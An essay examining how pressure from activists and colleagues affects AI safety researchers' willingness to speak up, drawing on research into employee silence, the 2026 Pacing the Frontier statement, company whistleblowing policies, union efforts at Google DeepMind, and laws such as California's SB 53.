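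Knowing people at a company provides some evidence. A friend can tell whether a researcher is honest and competent, which a stranger can't, but is much less able to tell whether that researcher has any power. People also find it easier to imagine that a company is harmful than that a kind, thoughtful friend is helping it do harm. Carlsmith allowed that his intuition might be unreliable.

Criticism can also lead observers to question their sympathy for the person criticized. *The moral critic of the AI industry* says its writer at first felt that Carlsmith deserved some understanding because his post seemed anguished. After Elmore called him a "Sellout" on X, the writer began to wonder whether this had been too forgiving. The writer didn't say they had changed their mind, only that her bluntness made it easier to work out what they thought.

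Elmore believes that friendship and status keep many other critics quiet. In a June 2025 entry in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, she wrote of effective altruists' "fear of losing face within the inner circle". One participant in the discussion of her farewell post was unsure whether she was right about jobs at AI companies, but agreed that fear of social risk was the main reason more people didn't openly oppose such jobs. There is no comparable testimony from anyone who condemned safety staff, befriended one and then changed their mind, although people whose views soften gradually may never notice the change.

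### Friendships that last

Some relationships survive blunt criticism. Shapira is a member of PauseAI US and has joined its protests, yet Elmore criticised him, among others, in their interview. He objected to her habit of psychoanalysing her opponents, and they kept talking amicably for nearly two hours. However, they agree about the main issue, and neither works for an AI company.

The best evidence that company staff can keep their friendships is indirect. According to Abraham Rowe, many effective altruists were befriending Anthropic's employees in 2026. Carlsmith's post drew hard questions about money and about whether he would sign a statement against superintelligence, but two commenters still treated his judgement as important. One critic began by saying that they really liked a lot of his writing, and another commenter thought he might come to play such an important role that he should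 take special care to avoid conflicts of interest.

Studies of abortion providers suggest that the social consequences of a stigmatised job vary greatly with local attitudes, even when the work is much the same. In two American studies, most providers didn't hide their work, because their friends and family widely supported it. Providers in one liberal state considered themselves lucky compared with those in conservative areas. As many as half the providers in two other American studies had experienced verbal threats or attacks over their work, compared with 15% in an Irish study.

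Safety staff may vary in the same way. An engineer who joined OpenAI's safety team from a bank might have friends who think the job sounds interesting and ask nothing more about it. A researcher who has spent ten years in the Bay Area's rationalist movement has more to lose, but also more friends who have taken similar jobs. Public accounts probably exaggerate the number of broken friendships, because people write about joining, leaving and falling out, while a safety researcher who is still close to a friend from PauseAI has little reason to post about it.

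## Effects on willingness to speak

For safety staff, "speaking up" can mean four things: objecting inside the company, speaking publicly while employed there, speaking after leaving, or defending the company to its critics. A researcher who says nothing to protesters outside the office may still argue hard against a launch in a meeting that day. The same pressure can discourage one of these acts and encourage another.

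### How the two pressures affect each act

| Act | Pressure from colleagues and managers | Pressure from activists |
|---|---|---|
| Objecting inside the company | Discourages it, because objections delay launches and managers decide on pay | Adds a reason to object but gives no credit, because activists can't see it |
| Speaking publicly while employed | Discourages it, unless the company's leaders agree | Encourages harsh criticism of the company but may punish mild criticism |
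| Speaking after leaving | Discourages it less, though shares, contracts and friendships still matter | Encourages it, since critics welcome people who leave |
| Defending the company | Encourages it as a sign of loyalty | Discourages it as a sign of selling out |

These are predictions based on what each group wants, not measurements. They suggest that someone with mixed opinions will rarely tell one audience everything they think. Suppose a researcher believes that the company's models are dangerous but that its rivals would handle them worse. Activists will welcome hearing that the models are dangerous, and colleagues will welcome hearing that rivals would do worse. The researcher can avoid trouble by telling each group only the part it welcomes, but then both groups will misjudge what the researcher believes.

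Leaving a company doesn't completely free people from social pressure. Daniel Kokotajlo criticised OpenAI in Fortune four months after quitting, and told Goldman he still had friends there working on AGI safety. A former employee may worry that harsh criticism will make life harder for friends who stayed.

### Why employees keep quiet at work

The best-known study of silence at work, *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), covers other industries. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees in fields such as finance, consulting and advertising. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at some point felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they thought was important. Only about half were generally comfortable speaking up. Nearly a quarter said they weren't, and the rest would speak only to certain people or about certain subjects.

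Most of those who spoke selectively could discuss a particular task or project but not wider problems with the organisation. A safety researcher may likewise find it easy to report a faulty test but hard to say that the company set the launch date too early. Managers who hear plenty of technical criticism could then wrongly conclude that their staff speak freely.

The most common reason for silence was fear of a negative label, which could damage relationships that people valued. One man who worked in information systems said that when he raised a concern, he was told to shut up and that he was becoming a troublemaker. He couldn't risk losing his job, and said he had become a "yes man". At AI companies, fear of being called a "doomer" or "decel" could also keep staff from raising concerns.

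Milliken and colleagues recruited their interviewees from part-time MBA classes at one university. Such students probably hope for promotion, and some earlier research suggests that employees who want promotion pass less bad news to their bosses. The sample may therefore have been quieter than average. The 85% also includes anyone who had kept quiet even once, in jobs they had held for four years on average, so it is a poor measure of how often people held back.

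Psychologists call the general reluctance to deliver bad news the "mum effect". Delivering bad news is a large part of a safety researcher's job. Colleagues expect it, which may make it easier, but safety staff also have to do it repeatedly, while most employees can usually avoid it.

In three later studies by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, described in NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up*, people who felt powerless tended to keep quiet, though less so when their supervisor seemed open to hearing from them. The studies were a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees in many industries. After OpenAI's reorganisations, many of its safety staff have had to work out more than once how open a new boss is to hearing from them.

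Employees also learn what is safe to say by watching what happens to others and talking about it. One person's punishment can therefore silence people who know little about the case. Korbak, Wang and Balesni feared this had happened after OpenAI dismissed them.

### When friends disagree

Early researchers in political science thought that cross-pressure, which voters face when their friends and contacts disagree with them, made people put off decisions and lose interest. By the late 1970s most researchers had dropped the idea because new surveys repeatedly failed to confirm it. One problem was that the early studies had inferred cross-pressure from social categories. Researchers assumed that a Catholic businessman's Catholic friends pulled him one way and his business friends the other, without checking whether he discussed politics with either.

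*The Consequences of Cross-Cutting Networks for Political Participation* (Mutz, 2002) revived the idea by asking people about real conversations. One of its two national surveys covered 780 Americans just before the 1996 presidential election. Respondents named up to three people they talked to about politics and answered five questions about how far they agreed with each. People whose contacts disagreed with them more were less likely to take part in politics.

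Mutz offered two explanations. Hearing opposing arguments may leave people unsure what they think, or people may know what they think but not want to upset anyone. The wish to avoid upsetting people should mainly affect public acts, since votes are secret.

A safety researcher who has become unsure whether a launch is dangerous may tell no one. One who is sure but dreads a quarrel may refuse to post about it under their own name but still report it through an anonymous channel.

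In an experiment that Mutz cites, Green, Visser and Tetlock told some participants they would have to justify themselves to groups that disagreed with each other. These participants tried to pass the decision to someone else, put it off, or get out of the situation. At an AI company, someone in the same position might leave a hard question to a committee, or stop going to parties where people ask about work.

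Later evidence for Mutz's main finding is weaker. Jörg Matthes and colleagues pooled the results of 48 studies and found no overall link between hearing opposing views and taking part in politics. Mutz had also acknowledged an earlier study in which conflict seemed to make people more active. Mutz returned to the question in *The Persistence of Cross-Cutting Discussion in a Politicized Public Sphere* (2025), partly because a theory tested at only one moment rests on weak evidence.

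In 1974, Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed a related theory, the spiral of silence, in which people who think their opinion is unpopular keep quiet, which makes it seem even less popular, so more people keep quiet. In 2018, Matthes, Johannes Knoll and Christian von Sikorski combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found an average correlation of only about 0.1 between feeling that others shared an opinion and being willing to express it. If half of a group felt supported and half didn't, that correlation would correspond to roughly 55% of the supported half speaking and 45% of the unsupported half.

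The link was stronger when people talked to family, friends or neighbours about issues that affected them directly. That is closer to the position of a safety researcher whose flatmate campaigns against AI companies.

All these studies concern ordinary political talk, where the usual risk is social awkwardness. Safety staff may also risk their jobs, which could make the effect larger. But they may have the thick skin that 80,000 Hours recommends, which would make it smaller. The research gives good reason to expect some silence when friends disapprove, but no reason to expect most people to stop talking.

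### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back something they are allowed to say because they fear the consequences. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Goldman that there was a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI. He also said the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish.

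When communications staff block a paper, the company stops a researcher who was willing to speak. A chilling effect occurs when researchers stop proposing such papers because they expect trouble. Counting rejected papers would reveal blocked papers but not this effect. Kokotajlo could have seen both problems during his roughly two years at OpenAI, but he was only one witness, who was critical of the company and had already left.

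He also described a slower process, in which the majority's opinion and employees' incentives shape which views people at a company consider reasonable. Someone who changes their mind this way won't feel silenced, because they no longer have an objection to raise.

OpenAI's old agreements with departing employees included a promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. This gave them a financial reason to stay silent at a point when a manager's disapproval should have stopped mattering. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. In May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's earned shares, and it released most former employees from the promise.

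The next month, current and former employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to the website AI for Less Suffering, they asked companies to stop using agreements that prevent people from criticising a company over risks, and not to punish employees who go public after other channels have failed. Only 13 people signed, and all four who still worked at OpenAI did so anonymously.

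Kokotajlo kept speaking, and in August 2024 he and William Saunders, another former OpenAI employee, wrote to the sponsor of a Californian AI safety bill that OpenAI's complaints about it "do not seem in good faith". It is much harder for current employees to sign a letter accusing their employer so directly on a specific issue.

In its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents, to non-profit groups that had criticised it. In October 2025, Joshua Achiam, then the company's head of mission alignment, wrote on X that this didn't seem great, and that he was saying so at "possibly a risk to my whole career".

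Achiam was still at OpenAI the following July, though he left later in 2026, so the risk he feared didn't materialise quickly. His case suggests that employees may expect a worse punishment than they get. But people decide whether to speak based on what they expect, and Achiam, a senior employee, thought public criticism could end a career. A junior researcher who expected the same might never have posted, and nobody outside the company would know.

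### The Pacing the Frontier statement

*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement on slowing down automated AI development published on 28 July 2026, is the strongest evidence against the idea that company staff are afraid to speak. It had 1,171 signatures at one early count and later reached 1,324, according to the software developer Willison. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to build the necessary tools.

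A copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures, of which 867 (about 76%) are named and 267 are anonymous. A few of the names are only first names or pseudonyms. One OpenAI employee, known online as roon, said he had signed under his real name but the organisers thought it would be cooler to list him as roon.

Outsiders can check a signer's full name and job title against the person's public profile, but if a signature is anonymous, they have to trust the organisers to have confirmed that the signer works where the list says.

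Far more people signed than the 13 who did in 2024. Safety staff such as Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Carlsmith signed by name, as did Achiam, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. But product staff, sales staff and recruiters also signed, so the total doesn't measure how willing safety staff in particular were to speak.

Signing was also unusually safe, because managers who had signed the statement would look absurd if they punished someone else for signing it. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety. A safety researcher at OpenAI could therefore see that the people in charge of their own work had signed.

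Anthropic and OpenAI not only let staff sign the statement but officially endorsed it, as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). For employees of these companies, signing was close to repeating company policy. The penalty for signing may have been almost zero, compared with the 6-point penalty inside the company for public criticism in the earlier example.

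The wording also made the statement easier to sign. The signers didn't ask any company to slow down yet or accuse any company of anything, so people could support the statement whether they thought a slowdown was urgent or merely possible. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had spoken to many signers and told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they didn't want a pause. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the statement as about as strong as it could be without losing important signers.

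Signing the statement could lose someone approval even though the chief executive supported it. Some outsiders thought it didn't go far enough. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called it "softpedaling" and objected to phrases such as "to realize AI's potential", which he thought made a deadly technology sound like a good thing that needed some extra care. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy was proud to have signed, but told followers who want faster AI progress that some of them wouldn't like this, and promised to fight against an endless pause.

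This may help explain why 267 people stayed anonymous. Some may have feared online harassment or the reaction of colleagues or a future employer, and others may dislike publicity. More than a fifth of signers withheld their names even though the statement was about as safe as a public statement on AI risk can be, so a riskier statement would probably have a larger share of anonymous signatures.

Nor did most employees sign. Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures on the first evening with the staff numbers on LinkedIn, and thezvi reproduced the results:

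| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The order fits the idea that people speak more easily where more colleagues agree with them, but the organisers may also have had more friends at Anthropic. Many of the other employees had probably not seen the statement yet, and others disagreed with it, so low percentages don't mean that everyone else was afraid. An anonymous survey would be more informative if it asked safety staff how often they had held back an objection and whose reaction they had feared.

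Signers' personal comments are better evidence of independence than their signatures, because signers didn't have to comment and only 76 of the 1,171 did. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote under his own name that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development", which went well beyond OpenAI's position. Geoff Penington, also at OpenAI, wrote on social media that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder to find.

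The statement may also have made later speech easier. John Schulman, by then chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. If people keep quiet because they think they are alone, as in the spiral of silence, a list of a thousand colleagues should encourage them to speak.

Signing alongside managers did not protect staff in disputes over other kinds of speech. Korbak, Wang and Balesni signed with their managers in July, and OpenAI dismissed them about two months later in a dispute over how they had handled information. Nobody has suggested that they were dismissed for signing.

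### Letters that challenge an employer

Employees behave differently when a letter is aimed at their own bosses. Paoli (2025), in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*, describes one addressed to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and other senior leaders. It warned that the company's approach to AI would do "staggering damage to democracy, to our jobs, and to the earth", and more than 1,000 employees signed it anonymously. An obvious explanation is that they feared the leaders they were criticising, though Amazon has far more staff than the frontier companies and its culture may be less open.

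Staff at frontier companies have also put pressure on their leaders. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter called *We Will Not Be Divided*. They urged both companies to keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. Signers could present the letter as support for their leaders' existing position, so it was a milder challenge than the Amazon letter. Still, it concerned a contract that the companies might want, and signing the letter could annoy a manager who wanted the deal.

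Employees may also speak less if they stop expecting results. Abdalla, who studied activism by technology workers, found that successes such as the cancellation of Google's Project Dragonfly have become rarer. One reason is that companies retaliate more, and another is that they now sign contracts that bar them from cancelling in response to pressure from workers. An AI researcher who knows this history could reasonably decide that protesting is riskier and achieves less than it did ten years ago.

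### Coxon's resignation

While working at Anthropic in July 2026, Jacob Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* by name, saying publicly that AI might need slowing down. His chief executive also signed. Coxon made his harshest public criticism only when he resigned in September, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

The day after an Anthropic researcher posted a warning about the dangers of AI development as he resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns and said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*).

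But Coxon researched pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, rather than safety, so his choice is a poor guide to what safety staff will do. If a capabilities researcher who fears AI resigns, the company has one fewer person doing the work that worries them. A safety researcher who resigns may get the same attention but gives up the chance to find the next dangerous flaw.

Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with much of Coxon's post and stayed at Anthropic, so safety staff there don't have to resign to say that AI is dangerous. Most of what they said was consistent with Anthropic's own warnings. Hubinger's admission that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence was bolder, because it described a gap in the company's work and not just a danger everyone faces.

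The topic therefore seems to matter as much as the audience. Employees can talk about extinction at a company whose leaders do. It is probably much riskier to say that a particular launch broke a promise or that a particular executive ignored a warning, and current safety staff seem to make such accusations in public far less often.

### Defending the company

Safety staff also have reasons not to answer critics they think are wrong. Confidentiality may stop them from giving their best examples. Colleagues may approve of a defence, but activists can take it as proof that the company has captured the speaker. Nick Laing's proposal to give less weight to people with money at stake would discount the defence in advance.

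Employees who think an online forum's readers have already made up their minds may decide that answering is pointless. Futility was the third most common reason for silence in Milliken and colleagues' interviews, according to NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence*. Those interviewees were talking about their bosses, but the reasoning applies just as well to such a forum.

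Hostility can also end a conversation, as it did when the OpenAI alignment researcher withdrew from Geoffrey Miller's discussion. When employees stop answering, critics hear mostly from company spokespeople and people who have quit. Neither group is likely to describe arguments that safety staff recently won, so critics may become more certain that safety staff never win any.

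## Measures that could ease the pressure

Critics, employees and lawmakers have suggested many ways to help safety staff cope with pressure from activists and colleagues, or speak despite it. Some are now company policy or law. Nobody has tested any of them on safety staff, so the case for each depends mostly on whether it addresses the right cause of the pressure.

### Savings, friends and conditions for leaving

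One reader responded to Holly Elmore's call to quit by recommending that employees have savings, outside friends and announced conditions for leaving. Under these conditions, an employee would seriously consider leaving if the company crossed a "yellow line" and would leave if it crossed a "red line".

Savings weaken the pressure from managers by making dismissal less frightening. Suppose two researchers each take home $240,000 a year after tax. One spends $80,000, so each year at the company pays for two years without a job. The other spends $220,000, so a year's savings last about a month. The first can more safely risk annoying a manager, but savings don't reduce friends' disapproval. Some effective altruists also live modestly but give away the money they don't spend, so they have no savings to rely on. Another reader estimated that quitting could cut an employee's donations by $100,000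 a year, and urged staff to stay and give more. Anyone who accepts that argument has a moral reason to keep the job as well as a financial one.

Friends outside the company can make up for cold coworkers, much like the social buffers that Ashforth and colleagues described. A friend who campaigns against AI companies may add to the pressure, but is also well placed to notice when an employee's opinions start to drift. After a bad week, a friend who never thinks about AI may be better company.

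Written conditions for leaving are meant to catch gradual changes of mind. "I'll leave if the company releases a model that fails its own published tests" is usable because a friend could check it and ask about it a year later. "I'll leave if the company stops caring about safety" is too vague. Even a good condition can fail if confidentiality hides the breach from the friend, or if the employee finds reasons why the breach doesn't count. The reader who proposed these safeguards accepted that possibly none of them works.

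There seems to be no public account of a safety researcher who wrote down such conditions and later acted on them. The essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* comes closest. It describes a researcher who objected inside the company before Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models, and who left after deciding that Google's contract restrictions were even weaker than OpenAI's. A shorter version in Transformer, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit*, describes how the researcher pointed out in an internal channel that the company had dropped its bans on weapons and surveillance work. Many colleagues were also disappointed, and objecting didn't isolate the researcher, though it didn't stop the deal.

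Staff can also get professional help from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that puts them in touch with lawyers. Its Third Opinion service lets them anonymously ask independent experts about a concern without revealing confidential information.

### Rules for talking to outside evaluators

Clear rules on contact with evaluators would reduce managers' suspicion of people with outside ties. An employee who followed a written rule and kept a record could later show that a conversation was allowed. The rules would have to specify who may talk to evaluators, what they may discuss, and who can quickly decide cases the rules don't clearly cover.

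The Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2026) adopted in January does not fill this gap. The policy lets staff report concerns to regulators, the police or Congress without telling the company, but it lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" and using unapproved communication channels as misconduct. An evaluator invited by OpenAI is not a public authority, but is hardly an ordinary third party. OpenAI's dispute with the three researchers it dismissed in October was partly about contact with such evaluators, and the company has since agreed that staff need clear rules.

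Rules can also be too cautious. If a lawyer had to approve every answer, employees would avoid suspicion, but evaluators would learn little and critics would have more reason to call the arrangement safety-washing.

### Sharing safety duties with product teams

Product colleagues resent safety reviews partly because somebody else imposes them. If a product manager's promotion depended on passing safety tests as well as launching on time, a reviewer who found a flaw early would be helping that manager. This would directly change the incentives that Ali and colleagues described, although no study shows that it makes safety staff more popular.

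Making everyone responsible for safety risks leaving no one in charge of it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a pattern at technology companies in which executives lose interest in a safety or ethics team and gradually cut its funding. When idealistic employees complain publicly, the company dissolves the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Product teams might also choose tests they expect to pass. Having a separate safety team set the tests would guard against this, but some of the friction would remain.

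### Protected channels for objections

A protected reporting channel lets someone object without first confronting a manager or the colleagues whose launch is at stake. OpenAI's reporting policy allows anonymous reports and treats AI safety concerns as a separate category. Its definition of retaliation includes "intentionally isolating" a person who raised a concern.

OpenAI handles safety concerns differently from reports of misconduct. A credible report of misconduct leads to an investigation, and normally an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and can pass the matter to the board's safety committee. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation. A researcher who thinks a launch is dangerous could therefore learn that the right executives had considered the danger and accepted it.

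AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive at any frontier company. AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations on the previous version, but found no right of appeal, no clear proof that the compliance team was independent, and no sign that employees could enforce the policy's promises in court. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* questioned how much of the original 2024 policy was public relations, since OpenAI published it after the row over its agreements with departing staff.

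Anthropic's published policy is narrower. According to AIWI, it covers only suspected breaches of the company's responsible scaling policy and leaves other misconduct to unpublished policies. But it seems to let outside research partners and evaluators report concerns too. One Anthropic employee wrote on a forum that they would simply post such a concern in a company chat channel. If most staff would do the same, a culture where they can raise concerns openly matters more than the hotline.

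Google DeepMind had not published its own whistleblowing policy by January 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) notes that Google's general code of conduct gives employees and the extended workforce ways to report concerns and forbids retaliation against them.

Anonymity offers little protection on a small team. If only three people have seen a test result, a report about it must have come from one of them. AIWI also warns that people who reported internally account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That figure may overstate the danger of internal channels, because most people try them first. *Call on AI companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their policies, cites American data showing that three-quarters of those who won awards for reporting financial wrongdoing had first reported it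 internally.

### Contracts that allow criticism

A company's internal channels are of little use to people who have left. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned over its military work and revealed that researchers' contracts barred them for life from criticising the company. Liguori had worked on using AI to save energy, not on safety. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) quotes Liguori describing the job as "building the nice face of the devil". Many critics of safety staff would say something similar about safety work.

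By early November 2026, Google had changed the contracts of new employees and said it did not apply the restriction to former employees. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reported that researchers wanted the old contracts changed too. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reported that the company was considering amending them at the start of December.

Pressure can change the rules on speech, as it did at OpenAI in 2024. Removing a non-disparagement clause lets people criticise the company after they leave, but former colleagues may still resent the criticism. Companies can also still require confidentiality. OpenAI distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, and its confidentiality agreements forbid the latter even after someone has left, unless the law protects the disclosure.

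### Making objections visible

A company could show activists that its safety staff object by publishing a yearly count of their objections, including how many delayed a launch, changed a safeguard or had no effect. If 40 objections led to 12 changes, a researcher could cite those figures at a party without revealing any secrets.

No frontier company appears to publish such a count. AIWI found nothing in OpenAI's policy about regular whistleblowing reports to the board, staff or public, though it acknowledged that the company might make some of them in practice. A company could easily inflate its count with trivial objections, so it would help to have an outside auditor read the records and confirm the totals. A small count could also reveal who was involved, and preventing that might require combining several years.

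### Anonymous signatures and a union

The July 2026 statement on slowing automated AI development allowed verified anonymous signing, in which organisers confirm where someone works but publish only the employer's name. This protects signers from both activists and colleagues, but critics can't respect them for signing without knowing who they are. The protection depends on the organisers keeping the list of names safe. If they confirm jobs through work email addresses, the employer may also have a record.

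A union would offer more permanent protection, since staff could raise objections through a representative. In May 2026, Google DeepMind workers in Britain asked the company to recognise the Communication Workers Union and Unite. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, reported that 98% of the Communication Workers Union's voting members at DeepMind backed the request. This is little evidence of what other staff thought, because DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted. The workers wanted an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. They also wanted Google to restore its old pledge on weapons and surveillance.

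Talks about voluntary recognition failed. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Google DeepMind replied that it had listened to the union's supporters and opponents and acted in good faith. Steinhorn described the vote as still to come on 1 December, so the staff did not yet have a recognised union.

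Reports differ on whether about 1,000 or 1,200 people would be included. Bot Mutiny describes them as staff in product-focused roles, so it is unclear how many safety researchers would benefit. Management argues that a union could bargain only over matters such as holiday pay and hours. If management is right, staff could win the ballot and still have no right to refuse a project.

The campaign has mostly been about military contracts, so a researcher worried about human extinction might find the union had other priorities. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people at American companies cared more about extinction than about contracts with war departments, and thought this might lead them to start their own union movement. A union could especially help with pressure from colleagues, because product engineers who belonged to it would defend a researcher's right to object even if they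 disagreed with the objection.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the law written most directly for safety staff. The table compares it with the other main rules as they stood in December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or certain colleagues with power to investigate |
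| California's general whistleblower law | In force | All employees, but not contractors | Suspected breaches of any law, including SB 53 | Government bodies, the police, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Federal bill, not law | People who develop or deploy AI | AI security vulnerabilities and AI violations | Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss |
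| EU whistleblower directive | In force | Employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors and others | Possible breaches of EU law | The company, public authorities and, in limited cases, the public |

SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

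The law also makes retaliation harder to disguise. According to the text published by FindLaw, an employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway. A judge deciding whether to stop the punishment temporarily must consider the chilling effect on other employees.

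Yet many disputes that trouble safety staff fall outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Someone who fears that a chatbot encourages self-harm would struggle to meet that test, because the deaths would be separate incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but warns that the wording is unclear and a court may have to decide. The law doesn't protect outside evaluators or employees' relatives, although Bay Area couples often both work in AI. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, so the company has more to fear from the employee's own lawsuit.

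The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would let workers who suffered retaliation get their jobs back with double back pay. It was introduced in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and 22 groups later wrote to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Legisletter's *S. 1792* still listed the bill in committee in June 2026, and it doesn't appear to have moved since.

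The European rules go further in that they can protect someone who goes to the media or a campaign group, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. OpenAI summarises these exceptions in an appendix for its staff in the EU. Google DeepMind's London staff come under British law instead.

A court can order a company to reinstate a researcher, but none of these laws can make colleagues friendly. Even OpenAI's broad definition of retaliation covers isolation only if it is intentional, and five people who each stop chatting to a colleague may not have planned it. Employment law does not apply to friends in protest groups. The law can only make speaking out less risky, which may help the employee's relationships with those friends if the employee then says something they respect.

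### What critics could do differently

Critics could direct their demands at company decisions and the executives who make them, as Michaël Trazzi did when he addressed his demand to an executive. An employee can agree with a protester that a launch was reckless, but it is hard to agree with a chant of "Quit your job!" and then go into the office. Critics could also start from fears they share with employees. White and colleagues' finding about shared identity offers slim support for this, because the students they studied had no moral disagreement with the other college.

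Critics could also say which acts by employees they would respect. Bagiński and Buteau, for example, suggest that people praise company staff who openly criticise the race to build AI. Critics could also praise staff who refuse a particular project, report a danger to the attorney general, or decline to sign an agreement that forbids criticism. This would give staff a way to regain critics' approval without resigning. But critics would naturally favour acts they can see, and those are often the ones that annoy colleagues most. A confidential report to the authorities might do more good than an angry post, yet earn no praise for years.

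Critics such as Elmore and Geoffrey Miller, who want staff to leave, think employees' comfort is the wrong goal. They see unease as a sound response to taking part in something terrible, and believe that relieving it helps the company keep its staff. A supportive team or a kinder protest could have that effect.

This objection is weaker against measures that make it easier to leave or speak. Savings help people resign, and contracts without gag clauses let them explain why. Published counts of objections could strengthen Elmore's case if they showed that, year after year, companies launched despite safety staff's objections.
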